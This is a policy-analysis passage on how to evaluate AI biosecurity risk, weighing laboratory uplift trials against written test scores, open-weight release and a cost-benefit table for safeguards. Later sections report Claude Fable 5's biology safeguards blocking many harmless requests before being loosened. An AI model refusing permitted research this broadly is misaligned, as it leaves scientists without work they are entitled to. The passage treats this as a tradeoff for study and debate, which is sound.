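Waiting up to six months for a trial is tolerable only if the developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards if a trial turns out badly. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't add safeguards to their copies, so evidence that arrives after the release is too late. This is a large gap in the proposal because open-weight models also beat experts on written biology tests.

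METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, even for closed models, because the filters that block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early also gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions. Righetti considers laboratory trials perhaps "first among equals" as evidence, but not a replacement for other tests.

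### What a trial cannot include

Even a slower, better-funded trial would have to use a safe substitute for the real task. Hong and colleagues had participants make a harmless virus, which is generally considered simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. These precautions were necessary, but they make success in the trial only partial evidence that someone could make something dangerous.

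Tests of end-to-end execution also face a legal limit. Making components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The treaty allows work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a government might argue that such a test was defensive. But other governments could not easily tell it from a weapons programme, and a private company would be in a much weaker position to argue this.

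The same article describes how this affected researchers at Microsoft, who used AI to design altered DNA sequences and test whether the companies that sell DNA would spot them. They did not make any of the sequences to check that they worked, having been warned that doing so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons". The researchers could therefore show a weakness in the screening, but not whether anyone could have exploited it.

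Because of these limits, trials with harmless tasks are more useful for reassurance than for proving danger. If beginners with AI cannot manage an easier task in good conditions, they are unlikely to manage a harder one in the same time. But if they succeed, that does not show they could complete the later, more dangerous stages, which no public trial has covered. Requiring direct proof of danger before adding safeguards therefore means requiring evidence that nobody can lawfully or safely collect.

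### False reassurance and needless restriction

A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model without enough protection or by restricting a model that would have added little danger. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely an attack is and what the model can do.

To illustrate the decision with invented figures, suppose safeguards cost legitimate research $100 million a year, an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards would prevent half of the outbreaks a dangerous model would otherwise cause.

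| Added chance of an outbreak per year, if the model is dangerous | Expected loss prevented per year | Safeguards are worth it if the chance that the model is dangerous is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | Never worth it |

In the first row, even a slight suspicion that the model is dangerous justifies safeguards, and a written test is enough to raise that suspicion. In the last row, safeguards would not be justified even if a trial had proved that the model was dangerous. A laboratory trial matters most in the middle row, where it could move a developer's estimate from above 20% to below it. But even a surprising result that lowered the estimate from 60% to 30% would not change the decision.

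People who favour acting on written scores can cite what happened after the 2025 trial. If a developer had dropped its safeguards when the paper appeared in February 2026, it would have based that decision on older models' failure to help beginners. Nine months later, Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had caused this failure. Written tests can detect such improvements within days of a model's completion.

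Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. This does not show that Claude gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere, or that all of them wanted weapons. But they were not beginners, so a trial of beginners would be a poor guide to how much a model could help them.

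The argument against basing release decisions on written scores is that they exaggerate the danger, because they leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard, and that the resulting restrictions hinder scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 in June with conservative safeguards that sometimes caught harmless requests and passed them to a weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions affected as "sometimes comically" broad.

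Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average doesn't show which users are affected most. If 2% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards interrupt half of those, biologists lose the better model in half of their biology sessions, even though only 1% of all sessions are affected.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, after two months. It kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology, where useful and dangerous work overlap. Researchers who develop vaccines or study poisons therefore still face most of the restrictions, although Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

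The change also shows that a developer can act on a written score at once, then narrow the restrictions as it learns which requests are harmless. Needless restrictions are therefore less harmful than they first appear, at least for a closed model whose developer keeps reviewing them.

Safeguards adopted because of written scores may never be lifted. New models are unlikely to score below the expert level again, so the scores will keep supporting the safeguards whether or not the models help anyone finish the work. OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies could change its conclusion, but each study tests models that are already out of date. METR suggests that developers work out in advance which trial results should trigger safeguards. Developers could also state which results would lead them to relax the safeguards, and how many later models those results would apply to.
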